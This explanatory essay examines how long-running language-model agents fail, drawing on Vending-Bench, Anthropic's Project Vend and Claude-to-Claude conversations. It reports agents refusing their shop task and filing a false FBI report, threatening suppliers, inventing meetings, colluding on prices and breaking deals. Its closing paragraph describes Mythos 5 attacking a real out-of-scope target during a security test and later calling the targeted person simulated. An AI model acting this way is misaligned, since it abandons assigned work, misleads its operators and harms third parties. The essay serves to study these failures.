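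Bad plans are harder to correct than slips in carrying them out. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the error came from a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Voting on each step can also miss a bad plan, because every step chosen may be correct under that plan.

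## Language models left running: a simulated shop and two chatbots in conversation

Every move in the Towers of Hanoi is either right or wrong, so errors are easy to count. Nobody has a list of right and wrong moves for an agent that runs a shop for months or keeps up a conversation with no purpose. Each message can seem sensible given the one before it, while the whole run ends up somewhere no person would have taken it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls the property lost in such runs *coherence*, which means that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of its goal and plan. In a simulated shop, agents lost coherence after forming one false belief about a delivery. Two copies of Claude in conversation moved away from ordinary talk without making any mistake.

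### A vending machine and $500

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had language models run a simulated vending machine. They chose the task because each part is easy and only its length makes it hard.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders goods by email. A second agent plays the person who does the physical work, such as filling the machine, collecting the cash and changing the prices. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about them. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the variety of goods, the weekday, the season and the weather.

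Each action takes between 5 minutes and 5 hours of simulated time. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took 5 to 10 hours of real time. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes and look them up.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods at their wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person did the task once, for five hours and without practice. The table shows some of the results.

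| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold in a run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 | 80% |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs, even though all five used the same weights and instructions. In its best run, it kept track of stock and average daily sales, and noticed that more people bought drinks at weekends, which the person had missed. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task, but they did it only once, so we can't tell how much their results would vary.

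### From a late delivery to the FBI

The shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong when the agent assumed that a delivery had already arrived. The email sent after each order gives an expected arrival date, but the goods may not arrive until later that day. The agent assumed that they were there in the morning and told its helper to put them in the machine. The helper reported an error because the storage was empty. The agent had also misread the rules and assumed that ten days without sales would end the business.

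| Message | What the agent did | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 190–193 | Searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an executive team that doesn't exist | The system has failed and the business is about to collapse |
| 245 | Sent a final notice of closure | Nobody will repair the system |
| 311 | Protested against the $2 fee | The business is closed, so it owes nothing |
| 359 | Reported a financial cybercrime to the FBI | Taking fees from a closed business is theft |
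| 391 | Refused to continue | The business is dead and the matter is for the police |
| 411–430 | Wrote a mock crime record, then a declaration that the business was physically impossible | As before |
| 471 | Described its own complete silence | As before |

The simulation had no way to close the business, so the fee continued. If the business had closed, a complaint about the fee would have been reasonable, and a report to the authorities might have been too. Each action fits what the agent assumed at the time, and each assumption rests on an earlier one. Anyone who accepted the agent's account of events so far would therefore see only a small deviation from a sensible shopkeeper at many of these steps.

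By its own count, the agent had lost $24 and still had $476. Backlund and Petersson note that a person could have recovered fully by waiting for the next email or checking the storage again later. Like Mario stuck against an obstacle, the agent lost the rest of the run in a position from which an expert would easily have escaped. Whenever it didn't use a tool, a program reminded it to continue its mission. It kept refusing until the run ended at message 1,076, when its reply was empty.

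Other runs began with the same kind of misreading but ended very differently. In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. Later it began to write out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when about half of its money remained. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It then sent a demand every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second.

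A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, while narrating its own story in the third person, it noticed the date on an old email. It then tried the delivery again, had the machine restocked and sold some goods.

These runs resemble the failures that Wang and colleagues traced in 95 runs by teams of agents. Something in the run flagged a deviation in 31% of their cases, but no response ever removed the false state that the error had created. In the Sonnet run, the helper's error message was a similar warning, but the agent kept the belief that had caused it and took the message as proof that the system was broken.

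### Does a full memory cause the breakdown?

Language models often do worse with longer inputs, so Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their 30,000 tokens of memory filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the memory became full. The correlation was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet's sales continued for 51 days after its memory was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before.

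The correlation is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, it is about 0.81. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that a full memory causes the breakdown, because an agent that writes many messages per simulated day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach any given message.

The input stops growing once the memory is full, so its growth can't explain a breakdown 51 days later. Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. They conclude that growing inputs can't be the only cause. Their evidence doesn't rule out that an important fact drops out of its memory and the agent never looks it up. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its notes every day but never read any of them.

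Removing the daily fee didn't help either. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day.

### Newer models in a longer simulation

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs the machine for a full simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is its money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

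In a competitive version in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a vending machine on the same busy street in San Francisco. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but the two aren't really comparable because the three machines were competing for customers.

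The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. A real shopkeeper might do that too, although price-fixing is often illegal. Unlike the departure in the Sonnet run, this one serves the goal the agent was given. An average balance can't distinguish between these two kinds of departure. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a later test with vending machines at several sites, similarly warns that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

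### Project Vend

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of real machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents choose the goods, prices and suppliers. Customers send requests through Slack, and people from Andon Labs restock the machines for a fee.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes the best known of these shops, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month in the company's San Francisco office. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

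Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the shop lost money because Claude consistently erred in the same direction. A single discount costs little and pleases a customer, but the losses from hundreds of them add up, like the effects of the slightly low insulin doses.

The shop's agent also had a breakdown like the one in the simulation. On 31 March 2025, it reported a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blazer and a tie. After employees pointed out that a language model can't do that, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security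 staff.

The agent recovered through another false belief. On 1 April, its notes described a meeting with security, which never took place, where it was told that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. It then went back to selling snacks. Unlike the simulated agent, this one dealt with people who kept contradicting it, which may have helped it recover.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. The shop now mostly made money. But staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had been chatting all night and had ended up discussing "eternal transcendence".

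### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

Anthropic had seen such conversations before. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, describes experiments in which two copies of the model talked to each other with almost no instructions except that they were free to do as they liked. Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200, on average about 96 times per conversation.

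By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and mutual gratitude. Many contained Sanskrit phrases or consisted largely of emojis, and some ended in messages that were almost blank. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, using the physics term for the states a system settles into. It had not trained the model to behave this way. In tests where the model had a specific task or role, about 13% of conversations went the same way within 50 turns.

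Scott Alexander's proposed explanation, in the essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (June 2025), is that Claude's character leans slightly towards warmth, openness and interest in its own mind. This hardly shows in a conversation with a person, but when Claude talks to Claude, each reply takes on the tone of the last message and leans a little further. Alexander compared this to asking an image generator to copy its own picture repeatedly, which turns a faint bias into a caricature.

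A toy model shows how this could work. Score each message from 0 for ordinary talk to 1 for pure mysticism. Suppose that Claude's reply keeps 90% of the score of the message it answers and adds 0.08:

$$m_{t+1} = 0.9\,m_t + 0.08.$$

The first reply to an ordinary message scores only 0.08, which few people would notice. After 30 replies the score is about 0.77, and it settles at 0.8 whatever the starting score. If the other speaker is instead a person whose messages keep half of Claude's score and add nothing, Claude's replies settle at about 0.15, even though Claude adds the same tilt to each reply.

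### What has tested the explanation

Other experiments show that small biases can grow when models read each other's output. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), Perez, Kovač and colleagues passed texts along chains of language models and tracked properties such as length, positivity and toxicity. The texts drifted towards particular values of these properties, and the pull was stronger when the instructions were open-ended. This fits the difference between Claude's free conversations and those with a task.

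In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models repeatedly paraphrased a text. The wording often ended up alternating between two versions, even when word choice was made more random or different models took turns. Loops between models can therefore end in patterns unrelated to spirituality. In *Models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, various models talked to copies of themselves and settled into different patterns depending on the model. The format of the conversation therefore can't fully explain the end point, and each model's own tendencies probably matter too.

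This evidence doesn't confirm the explanation in Claude's case. A direct test would measure the tilt in single replies, use it to predict where long conversations settle, and then change the tilt to see whether the end point changes.

Other explanations are possible, and several may be true at once. One is that the chatbots have no way to end the conversation. Because each always answers, they will thank each other and say goodbye indefinitely, with less to say each time. This would explain the emojis and blank messages but not the Sanskrit.

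Another explanation is that the models are continuing a familiar kind of story. People have written a great deal about machines that meet and discuss whether they are conscious, so a model that predicts text may turn to this subject as soon as it meets another AI and has no task. The system card gives this some support, since the copies reached the subject quickly in nearly every conversation, and a slight tilt would take longer to lead there. The later change from philosophy to gratitude and then to silence looks more like gradual amplification, but it may also be repetition, since a few near-empty messages make another one likely, as they did for the silent teacher.

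The behaviour could also reflect some kind of preference, and Anthropic described it in the system card's discussion of the model's possible welfare. But feedback could produce the same conversations even if the model had no preference about where they end, so the conversations alone aren't enough to establish whether it has one.

### A mistake or a tilt?

The derailed shop runs and the chatbot conversations can both end in near-silence after grand language about the universe, but repeated runs show that the shop's outcomes varied more. After a mistake about a delivery, one shop agent wrote to the FBI, another threatened its supplier and a third no longer called its tools correctly. The outcome depended on which false conclusion the agent happened to draw next, and many runs never went wrong. The chatbot conversations started freely and mostly ended in the same place. In the toy model, this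 is because the end point depends only on the tilt and on how much of the last message each reply keeps.

The remedies also differ. An agent can recover from a mistake if it takes in a single fact, such as the date on an email. A tilted conversation contains no false statement to correct, and bringing it back to an ordinary subject helps only for a while because the tilt remains. A lasting fix has to reduce the tilt or weaken the feedback, for example by giving the agent a task or a human partner.

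A single run can also contain both. The agent in the Sonnet run first went wrong because of a mistake, but its messages then became steadily more extreme, as did the deadlines in the Haiku run. No new misreading was needed for this escalation, because the models' own alarming messages filled their recent history and made further alarming messages likely, much as earlier errors lead to more errors in self-conditioning.

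UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against a real software project unrelated to its task during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The published evidence points to a distinct departure rather than gradual drift. After the intended methods had failed, the model turned to an outside target that it wrongly treated as part of the exercise. In Anthropic's replays, reported in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it took this step 83% of the time, or 13% when warned beforehand about harm to real people. Once it had started, it stopped unprompted in only 2% of replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a gradual change after this step, in that the longer the model continued,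 the more often it described the real person it was targeting as simulated.
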